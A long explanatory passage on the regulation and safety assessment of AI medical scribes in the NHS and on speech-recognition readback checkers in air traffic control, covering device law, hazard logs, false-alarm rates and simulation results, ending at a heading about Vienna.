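A software update can also turn a scribe into a medical device. A scribe that suggests the clinical code for asthma because the doctor said "asthma" is not a device, but a new version that deduced asthma from a wheeze and an inhaler probably would be. The MHRA tells makers to reconsider whether their product is a device every time they change it.

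The test sorts products by purpose before anyone considers how much harm their errors could do. The aspirin allergy that a scribe invented in the audit by Fox and colleagues could lead a clinician to withhold a vital treatment, but that danger does not affect whether the scribe is a device. Under device law, risk matters only when devices are sorted into classes, and a plain summariser is not classified because it does not count as a device.

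### What device status requires

The risk classes are I, IIa, IIb and III. From Class IIa upwards, an outside body has to certify the device before the maker can sell it. In Britain this is an "approved body", though for now the NHS accepts a European certificate too.

A scribe's class depends mainly on whether it allows "direct diagnosis". A product allows this if it provides a diagnosis by itself or supplies decisive information for one, or if its maker claims it can support a clinician in diagnostic tasks. Devices that allow direct diagnosis are in Class IIa, and most other software devices are in Class I.

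The MHRA does not give a class for each example, but the claim in Example 7 that the scribe "guides diagnosis" seems to meet the third condition. If so, adding one sentence to an advertisement could mean that software previously not regulated as a device must have outside certification, even if the software itself has not changed.

Makers of devices in every class must monitor their products after sale. Clinicians and patients can report problems to the MHRA through its Yellow Card scheme, which also collects reports of side effects from medicines.

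Few people used the Yellow Card scheme to report problems with scribes. HSJ (2026) reported that the MHRA had received five reports about them in the 12 months to the beginning of May, covering incorrect information, problems with saving files and patients' consent. When HSJ's journalists looked up the 23 suppliers then on NHS England's list, they found only three on the reporting website. The MHRA added the other 20 after HSJ asked about them.

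Given the error rates in published audits, five reports must be a tiny fraction of the errors that clinicians noticed. The July decision therefore removed plain summarisers from a reporting system that had barely started to record their errors. It also ended the maker's legal duty to look for problems. That may be the greater loss, because the duty does not depend on busy doctors filling in forms.

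| Requirement for a scribe in the English NHS | Not a device | Class I | Class IIa or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration with the MHRA | No | Yes | Yes |
| Certification by an outside body | No | No | Yes |
| Monitoring by the maker under device law | No | Yes | Yes |
| Safety assessment by the supplier (DCB0129) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Safety assessment by the NHS organisation (DCB0160) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

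### The safety standards that still apply

The last two rows of the table refer to NHS clinical safety standards, which cover all digital health products that the NHS in England uses, whether or not they are medical devices. DCB0129 applies to the supplier and DCB0160 to the hospital or practice that installs the product.

Each must produce a safety case, which is an argument, backed by evidence, that the product is safe enough for its intended use. The safety case is based on a hazard log, a running list of what could go wrong, how bad it would be and what the organisation is doing about it. NHS England tells organisations to name a clinical safety officer to oversee this work.

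Two assessments make sense because the supplier knows how often its software confuses drug names, but only the clinic knows how noisy its rooms are, how much time its doctors have to check a note, and whether a pharmacist will see the prescription.

A clinic's hazard-log entry for a wrong drug name might look like this invented example. The two drugs are real and have similar names.

| Field | Entry |
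|---|---|
| Hazard | A signed note names the wrong drug |
| Example | The doctor prescribes hydroxyzine, an antihistamine, but the note says hydralazine, which lowers blood pressure |
| Possible causes | The recogniser mishears the name; the language model replaces it while summarising; the room is noisy |
| Possible harm | Another doctor relies on the note and prescribes hydralazine, and the patient faints or suffers a dangerous fall in blood pressure |
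| Existing controls | The clinician reviews the note; a pharmacist checks new prescriptions |
| Risk with existing controls | Severity: major. Likelihood: a few wrong signed notes a year |
| Further controls | The software compares every drug in the note with the prescription in the patient's record and highlights differences; staff check a monthly sample of notes against recordings |
| Remaining risk | Severity: still major. Likelihood: lower, if the monthly samples confirm it |
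| Responsible person and review date | A named manager; the clinical safety officer reviews the entry every six months and after each software update |

The likelihood is the hardest part to fill in. Suppose a practice writes 1,000 notes a month that mention a drug, and the scribe gets a name wrong in one draft in 500. That makes two wrong drafts a month, or 24 a year. If clinicians catch three-quarters of them, six wrong notes a year enter the record. If they catch only half, 12 do. A hospital group that writes fifty times as many notes would have 300 to 600 wrong notes a year.

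Almost no clinic knows what share of errors its clinicians catch, and given the results of the Baltimore simulation, an entry that assumes they catch nearly all of them would be optimistic. A clinic that deletes every recording at sign-off also cannot run the monthly check in the table.

Clinicians may catch fewer of a scribe's errors over time. In February 2026 the MHRA held a workshop on how to define the purpose of medical AI, using the scribe TORTUS as one of its cases. Participants described a "reliance bias paradox", according to the MHRA's *Insights from the AI Airlock Phase 2 Simulation Workshop*. Clinicians who find that a scribe is usually right may stop checking its notes and miss the remaining errors. To notice this, a clinic would have to measure again, after a year or two, what share of errors its clinicians catch.

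Suppliers tend to emphasise training. Tim Cooper, a GP and clinical safety officer who works for the scribe company Heidi, argues in Healthcare Today's *Logging the hazard* (2026) that the missing safeguard is training clinicians to read the output critically, rather than regulation. Training is cheap and probably helps, but it leaves the error in the draft for the clinician to find, whereas an automatic comparison with the prescription would flag the wrong drug. The MHRA expects makers to reduce risks by design first, and considers warnings the weakest protection.

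The standards could do much of what device law does, but their value depends on how well each supplier and clinic carries them out. NHS England first promised template hazard logs and safety cases for early 2026. Its later page, *Adopting ambient scribing products in health and care settings*, lists further guidance, including example hazard logs, for 2026 and 2027. A small general practice without a safety specialist would find such templates useful now, though it can ask its regional NHS board for help. Inspectors from the Care Quality Commission, which regulates health services in England, may ask whether a clinic has deployed its technology safely and trained its staff, but they do not test the scribe.

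### The doctors' objections and the regulator's reasons

The Royal College of Physicians objects that scribes do more than transcribe speech. They also select the facts that matter for a summary, which the college says makes them "inference machines" whose selections can influence a doctor's decisions. The audits give this argument some support, because leaving out a symptom or a doctor's stated diagnosis changes what the next doctor knows, even though the software has recommended nothing.

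The college also dislikes a test under which similar products face different rules because of how companies market them, as in Example 7. It fears that when a scribe harms a patient, more of the responsibility will fall on clinicians and hospitals. The Medical Protection Society, which defends doctors in legal disputes, already tells them that they are responsible for the accuracy of notes from transcription software, including anything relevant that the notes omit.

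Other doctors and patient advocates complained that clinicians would have to judge products they were not trained to assess. BMJ's *AI scribes* gives the example of lossy compression, in which a scribe shrinks the recording by discarding sound the software treats as inessential. If this removed a quiet "no", even the transcript would be wrong. A doctor could hardly be expected to know how a product compresses audio. The supplier's safety case should cover this, but a clinic would need to know enough to ask about it.

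The MHRA's main reason is that the regulations define a device by its medical purpose, and it regards documentation as an administrative purpose. Its chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, also said that NHS organisations, suppliers and clinicians had been asking which products count as medical devices (reported in HTN's *MHRA clarifies regulatory medical devices status of ambient voice technologies* (2026)). NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter to NHS leaders that Tallon co-signed, adds that the guidance reflects the National Commission's call for a clear approach in proportion to risk.

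The industry body techUK welcomed the decision. Its *Ambient voice technology regulation* argued that a proportionate system would not impose identical requirements on a scribe and on software that reads diagnostic images. This is true, but the earlier arrangement already treated the two differently. A maker could classify its own scribe as Class I, while software that allows direct diagnosis needed outside certification.

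The joint letter tells NHS organisations to buy only scribes that can connect to their records, whatever the product's legal status. Another of the college's worries therefore looks weaker. Its clinical digital health lead, Anne Kinderlerer, said the decision could leave the NHS with a patchwork of scribes that do not connect to patient records.

The MHRA's reading of the 2002 regulations seems sound, and the college is still right that a bad summary can injure someone. Both can be true because the regulations do not take into account how dangerous paperwork could be. Changing that would take new law or a separate scheme. Participants in the February workshop liked the idea of a light scheme that would make every product used in healthcare visible to a regulator, including those that are not devices, without requiring the full quality system that device makers must have. They also suggested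 that companies publish a "disqualification statement" explaining why their product is not a device and how they prevent it from gradually taking on medical functions. The MHRA could not enforce such statements under present law.

### An investigation and a commission

Eight days after the guidance came out, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, announced an inquiry into scribes in hospitals. HSSIB's *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* says that hospitals are adopting scribes quickly though nobody fully understands how they affect safety, and that AI incident reporting may not be mature enough to reveal new risks. Investigators will look at how scribes have harmed or might harm patients, and who is accountable. They expect to report in summer 2027.

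The National Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, after hearing from more than 12,000 people. According to the MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the Commission proposed that new AI models start under close supervision, like learner drivers, and gain fuller authorisation if they perform safely. It also recommended continuous monitoring of AI devices, a way for the public to look up their safety records, and stronger enforcement powers for the MHRA.

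Most of these proposals concern medical devices, so they would not apply to a plain summariser unless the legal definition changed. The commission recommended updating that definition. It also found that self-declared Class I status leaves people with a limited understanding of a product's risks and benefits, and that some of these products may need more oversight before clinics use them, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*.

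Returning scribes to Class I would restore the maker's duty to monitor its product, but it still would not require anyone outside the company to check the notes before launch.

Two of the recommendations could help with scribes however "medical device" is defined. One would have contracts set out which risks the supplier controls and which the clinic controls, so that frontline staff do not carry the whole burden. The other would have health departments develop a toolkit to help organisations judge whether they are ready to use AI. The government and the MHRA said in September that they would respond formally later.

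### The United States and the European Union

American law also starts from what the maker intends. The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act excludes several kinds of software from its definition of a device, including software for the administrative support of a health care facility. A scribe that only drafts notes could reasonably count as administrative, although the Act does not mention scribes. The Act also excludes some software that makes recommendations to clinicians, if they can independently review the basis for each recommendation. A scribe that suggested diagnoses and showed the basis for them might therefore avoid device regulation in the United States, while the MHRA would treat it as a device.

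The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can also choose not to enforce its rules against low-risk products that are technically devices. It then does not expect the maker to apply for review before sale or to register the product (Bipartisan Policy Center, 2025).

The European Union's Medical Device Regulation (2017/745) also goes by the maker's intended purpose, but it classifies software more strictly. Its Rule 11 puts software that informs decisions about diagnosis or treatment in Class IIa or higher, depending on how much harm a wrong decision could do. Britain still uses the classes from an older European directive. A scribe that suggested treatments but made no diagnostic claim might therefore be in Class I in Britain, but would need outside certification in the EU. It would also need certification in Northern Ireland, where the EU regulation applies. The MHRA's July guidance covers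 only England, Wales and Scotland.

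## Misheard instructions and the attempt to catch them by software

Misheard radio instructions caused deaths long before anyone tried speech recognition in air traffic control. On 19 February 1989, a Boeing 747 freighter, Flying Tiger Line Flight 66, was approaching Kuala Lumpur from Singapore. The controller told the crew to "descend two four zero zero", meaning 2,400 feet. The captain heard "two" as "to" and answered, "Okay, four zero zero." The crew descended towards 400 feet, and the aircraft hit a hillside roughly 500 feet above sea level, killing all four people on board.

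The captain read the mistake back, which gave the controller a chance to stop the descent, but the controller did not correct it. The instruction was also non-standard. The standard wording, "two thousand four hundred feet", is much harder to mishear. Code7700's *Case Study Flying Tiger Line 66* refers pilots to a technique called "Never Say To and For", because both words sound like numbers.

Other safeguards failed too. The minimum height at that point was 2,400 feet, according to Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Boeing 747-249F N807FT, Sunday 19 February 1989*. A crew that checked the chart should therefore have questioned 400 feet. The first officer, who was flying, had complained of having no chart in view. The crew also ignored the ground proximity alarm. The investigators still gave the misinterpreted clearance as the most probable cause.

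The people on the radio made this mistake, and no software was involved. None of the aviation studies discussed here reports an accident or incident traced to speech recognition, but this is weak evidence of safety because controllers have barely begun to use it.

A recogniser could easily have made the same mistake as the captain, because "two" and "to" sound identical. If it had transcribed the instruction as "descend to four zero zero", a program comparing that transcript with the readback would have found a match. To catch the error, the program would also have had to check whether 400 feet was a plausible altitude there.

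### How often controllers miss a wrong readback

The HAAWAII project, funded by the European Union and led by the German Aerospace Center, set out to develop an automatic readback checker. Its partners included the air traffic control providers Isavia in Iceland, NATS in Britain and Austro Control in Austria. Helmke, the project's leader, says that 1 to 4% of utterances contain readback errors and that controllers miss 40 to 60% of these errors.

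These ranges cover very different kinds of work. *Readback Error Detection by Automatic Speech Recognition to Increase ATM Safety* (Helmke, Kleinert and colleagues, 2021) cites American studies from the 1990s in which controllers caught 90% of wrong readbacks from aircraft en route, 63% in airport towers and 50% on approach. Controllers seem to miss more when the radio is busier. A later American study of approach control found that they missed 92%, but it may have counted errors differently. In HAAWAII's own recordings from Iceland, controllers left 22% uncorrected.

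Very few of these errors cause an incident. Chen, Kopald and colleagues (2017), in *Read Back Error Detection using Automatic Speech Recognition*, estimated how many readback errors occur for every runway incursion they cause (a runway incursion is when an aircraft is on a runway without permission). They work at MITRE, a non-profit company that does research for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs American air traffic control. They assumed 500 towers with two radio frequencies each and one readback error per frequency per hour. Over six years, they attributed 129 incursions to errors that controllers had missed:

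$$\frac{500 \times 2 \times 52{,}560 \text{ hours}}{129} \approx 407{,}000$$

An estimated one readback error in 407,000 led to a runway incursion. The estimate assumes that every tower operates 24 hours a day, which many do not, so the risk per error is probably somewhat higher. It also excludes wrong altitudes in flight, as on Flight 66.

Some papers make the problem sound much bigger. *SCOPE* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) says in its summary that readback anomalies are implicated in about 80% of aviation incidents, but its introduction gives the same figure for miscommunication of any kind, including cases where it was only a circumstance of the incident. The 2021 HAAWAII paper also cites a European figure that miscommunication causes about 30% of incidents.

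### How HAAWAII compared the instruction with the readback

The project's rule-based checker transcribes both the controller and the pilot, and compares the structured commands rather than the words. It matches each reply to its instruction by callsign. If no reply comes within a set time, such as 30 seconds, it records a missing readback.

Software matches callsigns much more accurately when it has radar data on nearby aircraft. At one of the three air traffic control providers, it got the callsign right in 95% of utterances with radar data and 79% without it. Flight plans can supply the callsigns of aircraft that are not yet on radar. The project had no flight plans for its later tests in Iceland, where 10% of the callsigns controllers used were missing from the radar data.

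A useful checker also has to follow the conversation after the readback. In one of the project's examples, Lufthansa 400 asks for flight level 380 and the controller clears it to climb to 370, but the pilot reads back 380. The checker should warn the controller at once, then cancel the warning if the controller repeats 370. The project planned to use a yellow light that would turn red if nobody corrected the readback within a few seconds. In another example, the controller answers a wrong readback with "roger", and the warning stays on.

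Pilots also leave out words that the rules require. Between 26% and 42% of pilots' utterances lacked a unit, such as feet or knots. The project had agreed with the international controllers' federation to treat a missing unit as an error, but Helmke and colleagues calculated that this would produce at least one alert a minute. The version they tested in 2022 allowed pilots to omit the unit.

### Why a good checker can still give mostly false alarms

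"False alarm rate" can mean the share of correct readbacks that trigger an alert, or the share of alerts that are wrong. The HAAWAII papers use it in the second sense. The two rates can be very different because nearly all readbacks are correct.

Suppose pilots make 1,000 readbacks, of which 20 are wrong. The software detects 80% of the wrong ones but also flags 5% of the correct ones. (These are illustrative figures.)

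| Readbacks | Number | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 20 | 16 |
| Correct | 980 | 49 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | **65** |

Only 16 of the 65 alerts, about a quarter, flag actual readback errors. The software wrongly flags only 5% of correct readbacks, but correct readbacks are 49 times as common as incorrect ones.

HAAWAII aimed to detect at least half of all readback errors while keeping false alerts to no more than 10% of all alerts. To stay within that limit in the example, the software could flag at most one of the 980 correct readbacks, because a second false alert would raise the share to 11%.

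Helmke and colleagues worked out how accurate the software would have to be:

$$\text{share of alerts that are false} = \frac{(1-p)\,e}{p\,r + (1-p)\,e}$$

Here p is the share of readbacks that are wrong, r is the chance that the software correctly recognises both the instruction and the readback, and e is the chance that it gets at least one of them wrong. (The software can also reject a command it is unsure about, so r and e need not add up to 100%.)

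They set p at 2%. They took r as 78% and e as 2.6%, based on one of the best earlier systems and assumed figures for pilots. With these values, 62% of alerts would be false. To reach the 10% target, e would have to fall below about 0.2%.

A low r does much less harm. If the software recognised both sides correctly only half the time but was wrong 0.1% of the time, 9% of its alerts would be false. It would miss half the errors, but the controller could usually trust an alert. A checker should therefore give no alert when its confidence is low, which is why the project was willing to accept a detection rate of only 50%.

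### Results from Iceland

By 2021 the project had transcribed about 18 hours of radio speech from the three providers. After training on six hours of local recordings, the recogniser had word error rates of about 10% for controllers and 20% for pilots. Pilots' speech is harder to transcribe because they shorten their messages and their audio is worse. The team did not yet have results for readback errors.

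In 2022 Helmke and colleagues tested the checker on 7.7 hours of speech, not counting silences, recorded in Isavia's operations room in the summer of 2020. The recordings contained 6,720 utterances in about 2,200 conversations, and 87 of these conversations had a readback error. The paper's summary gives word error rates of 5% for controllers and 10% for pilots, but its detailed results list 2.9% and 10.4% for Isavia.

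The team ran the rule-based checker on software transcripts, then on human transcripts and hand-checked commands. They also tried a neural network, both alone and as a second check on the rule-based checker's alerts.

| Method and input | Errors detected (of 87) | False alarms | Share of alerts that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, with hand-checked commands | 84 | 19 | 18% |
| Rules, with human transcripts | 82 | 113 | 58% |
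| Rules, with software transcripts | 72 | 163 | 69% |
| Neural network, with software transcripts | 37 | 133 | 78% |
| Rules and network combined | 71 | 145 | 67% |

The combined version detected 82% of the errors, above the target of 50%, but two-thirds of its alerts were false. It raised a false alarm in about 7% of conversations without an error, close to the 5% in the illustration.

Better speech recognition alone would not have fixed this. The rules produced 113 false alarms even with human transcripts, mostly because the software misinterpreted the words. In one exchange, the controller cleared an aircraft to climb to flight level 390 and told it to cross the waypoint RAPAX at 08:38 or later. The pilot repeated this correctly but more briefly, and the software failed to interpret the time restriction in either message.

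The detection rate may be too high because the team used software to pick out possible readback errors and then checked those by hand. Any error the software missed at that stage would not be among the 87.

The 87 errors also include many that a controller might not care about. About half were missing readbacks. A crew that reads back a wrong radio frequency may find the right one or call the controller again, but a wrong flight level could need immediate action. The team counted errors "according to the book", so even some correct alerts could be a nuisance in practice.

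### A better result on an easier mix

In May 2022 six Isavia controllers acted out 76 exchanges, taking the parts of both controller and pilot. They made deliberate errors in 51 of the readbacks and got 25 right. The checker detected 42 of the errors and raised six false alarms, so only 13% of its alerts were false. (The paper's summary gives slightly lower figures, 80% for detection and 11% for false alarms.)

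The checker flagged six of the 25 correct readbacks, or 24%, a larger share than in the operations room. The share of false alerts was still far below the 67% found there, because two-thirds of the readbacks in this test were wrong. If the checker performed the same way on 1,000 readbacks with 20 errors, it would give about 16 real alerts and 235 false ones. Twenty-five correct readbacks are too few for a precise estimate, but the test does not show that controllers could trust the alerts at work.

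Artificial data can exaggerate the software's performance in other ways too. The neural network detected 98% of errors in a test set that the team made by changing values in real transcripts, but only 43% of those in the operations-room recordings. Part of the gap arose because the network was designed to detect wrong readbacks, not missing ones, and missing readbacks made up half of the real errors.

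### MITRE's test at New York's JFK airport

Chen and colleagues at MITRE had encountered the same problem five years earlier. They tested recognisers on 6,659 radio messages from John F. Kennedy International Airport. A general-purpose model had word error rates of 29% for controllers and 61% for pilots. A model trained on 127 hours of air traffic recordings had rates of 15% and 32%.

They then simulated alerts for one instruction, "hold short," which means to stop before entering a runway. Controllers gave it 220 times, and pilots read it back completely 199 times. The software would have flagged 19 of the 21 incomplete or missing readbacks. It would also have flagged 18 of the complete ones, so nearly half of its 37 alerts would have been false.

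The MITRE software would have wrongly flagged 9% of the complete readbacks, a larger share than HAAWAII's software did in Iceland. MITRE's alerts were still right more often, because almost 10% of the readbacks broke its rule. If only 20 in 1,000 readbacks contained errors, the same performance would make over 80% of alerts false.

Many of the 21 cases did not need an alert. Controllers had already corrected five of the nine replies that left out the instruction altogether. Accepting a readback that contained either "hold short" or the runway would have cut the number of cases from 21 to nine, but a pilot who repeats only the runway number might be planning to taxi onto it.

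The team also studied 150 conversations between ground controllers and pilots at JFK to learn which differences between an instruction and the pilot's reply controllers accept. Pilots could change the order of an instruction, leave out "left" or "right" when taxiing, or answer a request to change frequency with "See ya". Controllers asked for a correction in only three conversations. In one of these, a controller told a pilot to cross runway "three one left" and the pilot read back "one three left". The controller repeated the instruction, but the pilot made the same mistake and got it right only after the controller stressed the runway.

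A checker must therefore account for which differences controllers tolerate as well as what the rules require. MITRE proposed alerting only when a difference is unusual for pilots, unacceptable to controllers and objectively unsafe.

### Language models as readback checkers

Researchers have since turned to large language models, which should better handle the many ways pilots rephrase instructions. Three papers from 2026 report progress, but the tests used recordings or prepared text, and no controller used the systems at work.

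Deng and colleagues built a checker called SCOPE that classifies a readback, explains any mismatch and suggests a correction. It can also label an exchange as unknown instead of assigning it to a known category. On partly synthetic data, it classified 91% of exchanges correctly and corrected 97% of the faulty readbacks. If it misclassified 9% of live exchanges, it would make about 90 mistakes in every 1,000 exchanges, which would contain perhaps 20 real readback errors. Only the mistakes that flagged a correct readback as faulty would be false alarms.

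Chang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, gave language models 1,000 written readbacks, of which 700 were deliberately wrong. Without examples or extra training, the models judged 71% to 79% correctly, compared with the 70% a program would score by calling every readback wrong. Three small models reached 93% to 95% after training on similar examples. The paper warns that the test does not show how often readback errors occur in live traffic or whether a model is ready for use.

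The models were weakest on conditions. "Climb to flight level 350" and "climb to flight level 350 after RIVER" share most of their words, but a pilot who misses the condition may climb too early. The models also differed widely in how they judged risk. GPT-4o mini underestimated it in 46% of the examples, while another model did so in only 5%. Most of the models tested on this task were small or older, so the strongest current ones may do much better.

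Neither test included the errors that a recogniser makes on noisy radio speech. *Towards Proactive Air Traffic Safety with Speech LLMs* started from audio, and its model had a word error rate of 1.2% on clean simulated speech from controllers but 16.7% on real Czech-accented recordings. The second figure excludes utterances of fewer than four words, although a correct readback can be as short as "one eighty".

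In a separate test on written transcripts, the model labelled the callsign, command and value all correctly in 21 of 56 samples. The paper attributes much of this shortfall to inconsistent labels in the test data. In one case the model lost credit for leaving "at" out of "at one four knots", an omission that does not change the meaning. The paper demonstrates readback checking only through individual examples, so it gives no detection or false alarm rate. It cites an earlier comparison by Pilmannová, in which people judged readbacks with 95.6% accuracy and an automatic system with 59.9%.

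Even a perfect checker would miss some misunderstandings, because a pilot can repeat an instruction correctly and still act on it wrongly. Deng and colleagues mention the 2024 runway collision at Haneda airport in Tokyo, in which a crew mistook a message about their place in the departure queue for permission to enter the runway. A crew could read such a message back word for word without revealing the mistake.

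### What the alerts do to a controller's attention

The FAA studies suggest that a controller gives roughly 100 instructions an hour. At that rate, the 65 alerts in the illustration would be spread over ten hours, or about one every nine minutes. A real alert would come about every 37 minutes.

Some of the real alerts would also flag errors that the controller would catch anyway. If the controller misses 40 to 60% of the 20 wrong readbacks, or 8 to 12 errors, software that detected 80% of those would add 6 to 10 useful warnings. It may well detect fewer, because a faint or garbled readback is hard for both people and software to make out.

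The checker could wait a few seconds before alerting, to see whether the controller corrects the pilot. Ten retired controllers who advised MITRE liked this idea, and it would remove alerts about errors the controller had already noticed. But it would not remove the 49 false alarms, because a controller has no reason to correct a correct readback. Only about one in six to one in nine of the remaining alerts would be real.

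Helmke and colleagues expect that controllers would start to ignore a checker that gave too many false alarms. That would be reasonable if three alerts in four were wrong, but controllers would then miss the real warnings. If they checked every alert instead, they would have to either look away from the traffic to read the text or ask the pilot to confirm. Asking adds a message to a busy frequency, and controllers seem to miss more readback errors when the radio is busy. False alarms could therefore cause some of the errors that the checker is meant to catch.

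Too much trust in the software would also be dangerous. In the illustration, it misses four of the 20 errors without any sign that something is wrong. A controller who keeps listening carefully would catch about two of these, while one who relies on the software would miss all four.

To make the alerts more trustworthy, the 2021 HAAWAII paper suggests checking commands against radar data and using several recognisers, with an alert raised only when they agree. The system could also limit alerts to the most dangerous differences. Chang and colleagues asked 40 controllers in China, Singapore and India to rate the severity of different errors. The controllers rated errors in altitudes, runways and callsigns as considerably more severe than errors in speeds and radio frequencies. A checker that ignored wrong frequencies would miss some real errors, but controllers might take its remaining alerts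 more seriously.

None of these studies measured how controllers respond to such alerts over weeks of ordinary work. Helmke and colleagues called for simulations with controllers in 2022, but Helmke later argued that laboratories cannot settle which errors deserve an alert, because real errors are so rare. Their rarity would also make it hard to study controllers' trust in the alerts in a simulation. To see enough errors in an afternoon, researchers would have to plant far more than usually occur, and a much larger share of the alerts would then be correct than in ordinary work.

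## A full safety assessment: speech recognition at the controller's desk

A readback checker interrupts the controller only when it detects a mismatch, but software that highlights aircraft or fills in radar labels would change the screen with almost every radio call, so controllers would see its errors all day. European law requires a safety assessment before anyone introduces such a system in a control room. Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues carried one out at the design stage as part of SESAR, the European Union's research programme for air traffic management. They identified eight hazards, rated all of them as having no immediate effect on safety, and concluded that speech recognition does not increase risk.

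The Danish consultancy Integra did the assessment. Its staff wrote the paper with people from the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and the Spanish research centre CRIDA, which helped run the two simulations that supplied the evidence.

A SESAR assessment estimates both how far a new tool reduces existing risks when it works as intended and how much risk it adds when it fails. The paper concentrates on failures.

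### Four uses and eight hazards

The assessment covered four uses of the software:

1. It highlights an aircraft on the radar screen when the pilot calls, so the controller can find it quickly.
2. It highlights an aircraft when the controller calls it, so the controller can check that they are about to change the right label.
3. It lists the controller's commands in a separate window, for reference.
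4. It puts the commands into the aircraft's radar label.

Experts went through diagrams of each use step by step, looking for points where a failure could create an unsafe situation. Three controllers then met with designers and safety specialists to judge how bad the effects would be.

| Hazard | Expected effect |
|---|---|
| 1. The output arrives late | The controller may concentrate on one flight while waiting for it |
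| 2. A pilot calls and no aircraft lights up | The controller searches the screen, as now |
| 3. The controller calls and no aircraft lights up | Negligible, since the controller is already looking at the aircraft |
| 4. A pilot calls and the wrong aircraft lights up | The controller may give the instruction to the wrong flight |
| 5. The controller calls and the wrong aircraft lights up | Minor, for the same reason as hazard 3 |
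| 6. A command is missing | The controller enters it by hand |
| 7. A wrong command appears, or one that nobody gave | The controller has to notice it and correct it |
| 8. A command appears on the wrong aircraft | The controller has to notice it, or monitoring software should reveal it |

The severity class determines the safety objective:

| Severity class | Worst effect | Safety objective |
|---|---|---|
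| 1 | Accident | Less than once per billion flight hours |
| 2 | Serious incident | Less than once per million |
| 3 | Major incident | Less than once per 100,000 |
| 4 | Significant incident | Less than once per 1,000 |
| 5 | No immediate effect on safety | None |

The group put all eight hazards in class 5, so none of them has a numerical limit.

This seems reasonable for most of the hazards. If the software does nothing, controllers work as they do today, though perhaps a little more slowly because they expected help.

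Hazard 4 is harder to dismiss. The paper concedes that a wrong highlight would reinforce the controller's belief that they were addressing the right flight, and that the wrong aircraft could then change course or altitude. It says this is not much worse than today's occasional mix-ups between similar callsigns, and that the readback or a second controller would clear up the confusion. But if the controller addresses the highlighted aircraft by its own callsign, its crew can read the instruction back correctly without revealing the mistake. There may also be no second controller. In the Madrid simulation, one person did both jobs, as is typical at night.

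### Causes and design requirements

The team drew fault trees to find out how each hazard could arise. A fault tree has the hazard at the top and its possible causes below. In the tree for a wrong command, one branch covers cases where the controller uses words the software cannot interpret, and another covers cases where the controller speaks correctly but the recogniser misrecognises the words.

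The team also worked upwards from the parts of the software, to see what would happen if each one failed. This can reveal a single fault that causes several hazards at once. One part predicts which commands the controller might give next, using radar, flight plans, weather and past traffic. The recogniser normally cannot recognise a command that this part did not predict. It could therefore miss many commands together if the input data is bad, or in an emergency, when controllers are more likely to say something unusual.

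The requirements limit the prediction's failure rate to 10% or half the share of commands that the software fails to recognise, whichever is lower. If the software recognises 92% of commands, the prediction may fail for at most 4%.

Other requirements cover speed, accuracy and the controller's ability to intervene:

- A recognised callsign should reach the control system within one second of the end of the controller's transmission. For 99.9% of transmissions, the rest of the output must follow within two seconds.
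- The software should recognise more than 85% of controllers' commands and get fewer than 2.5% wrong. For pilots, the figures are 75% and 5%.
- It must recognise all the common types of command about equally well.
- It must not highlight a callsign when its confidence is low.
- The controller must be able to correct or reject any value, and should be able to switch the software off.

Since class 5 has no safety objective, the team based these figures on what controllers would need for their work. The 2.5% error rate is therefore a judgement about what is acceptable and was not calculated from the probability of an accident.

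### How a wrong level could stay on the screen

Suppose a controller clears Speedbird 42 to flight level 120 and the software extracts 110, as in the earlier constructed example. This is hazard 7, and several defences apply in turn.

1. A logic check discards commands that make no sense. Flight level 110 is a perfectly ordinary level, so the command passes.
2. The label shows 110 in purple, which tells the controller that the value came from the software. The controller can click to reject it or type in 120.
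3. If the controller does nothing for ten seconds, the system accepts 110.
4. The pilot, who heard 120, reads back 120 and descends to it. A controller who compares the readback with the label has another chance to see the mistake.
5. Monitoring software compares the aircraft's flight with the label. It can raise an alert when the aircraft levels off at 120 instead of continuing to 110.

The last defence may come late. An aircraft descending from flight level 200 at 1,500 feet a minute would take more than five minutes to reach flight level 120. Until then, its path looks the same whichever level the pilot is aiming for, and the controller could clear another aircraft to 120.

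Pinska-Chauvin and colleagues suggest a faster check using data that aircraft already transmit by a radar system called Mode S. This data can include the altitude the crew has selected on the autopilot, so a mismatch with the label would show up soon after the pilot dialled in 120.

The only protections the hazard table lists against a wrong command are that the controller corrects the value and that the controller turns the software off if errors persist. Both depend on the controller noticing the error. The table covers unnoticed errors only under hazard 8, where the command is applied to the wrong aircraft. Elsewhere the paper relies on monitoring aids to stop unnoticed errors from escalating, so a control room without good monitoring aids could not simply adopt the same severity rating.

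### Madrid: almost no wrong callsigns

The two simulations used different prototypes with different aims. In November 2021, the Spanish air traffic control provider ENAIRE, the technology company Indra and CRIDA tested the first three uses with two controllers. They handled medium to heavy traffic in two of Madrid's night-time en-route sectors, combined into one for the exercise.

The developers wanted the software to produce almost no wrong callsigns, and accepted that it might recognise only 50% to 85% of the callsigns spoken. The software highlighted an aircraft only if it had recognised the complete callsign and found it in the flight plans. A white circle then flashed around the aircraft for five seconds.

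In the simulation, the software recognised 84% of the callsigns that controllers spoke and 67% of those that the simulation pilots spoke. On recordings of real traffic from several Spanish sectors, it recognised 127 of 143 callsigns from controllers but only 77 of 158 from pilots, or 49%, just below the range. The real pilots flew for 29 airlines from 18 countries, and their audio was noisier.

The software identified no callsign wrongly, but the real recordings contained only 301 callsigns, so the true error rate could still be as high as 1%. Requiring a complete match does not rule out errors, because the software could still mistake one callsign for a similar one in the flight plans, as in the earlier example of Austrian 231 and 331.

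The system was less accurate with commands. In the simulation, it identified the type of command, such as a descent, 89% of the time. It got the whole command right, including the value, 72% of the time, and both the command and the callsign right 60% of the time. These figures cover only the five types of command the developers had optimised it for. Accuracy suffered partly because the controllers, whom the team had encouraged to test the system, gave longer and more complicated instructions than usual.

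The highlight appeared after 0.9 seconds if the callsign came at the end of the message, but could take 3 seconds if it came at the beginning, which the controllers found too slow. Some of that delay may have been the time taken to say the rest of the message.

The two controllers' workload scores and awareness of the traffic improved slightly on average, but two people are too few to show much. They said they would accept an occasional wrong highlight if the software recognised more callsigns.

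### Vienna: more recognition, a few errors

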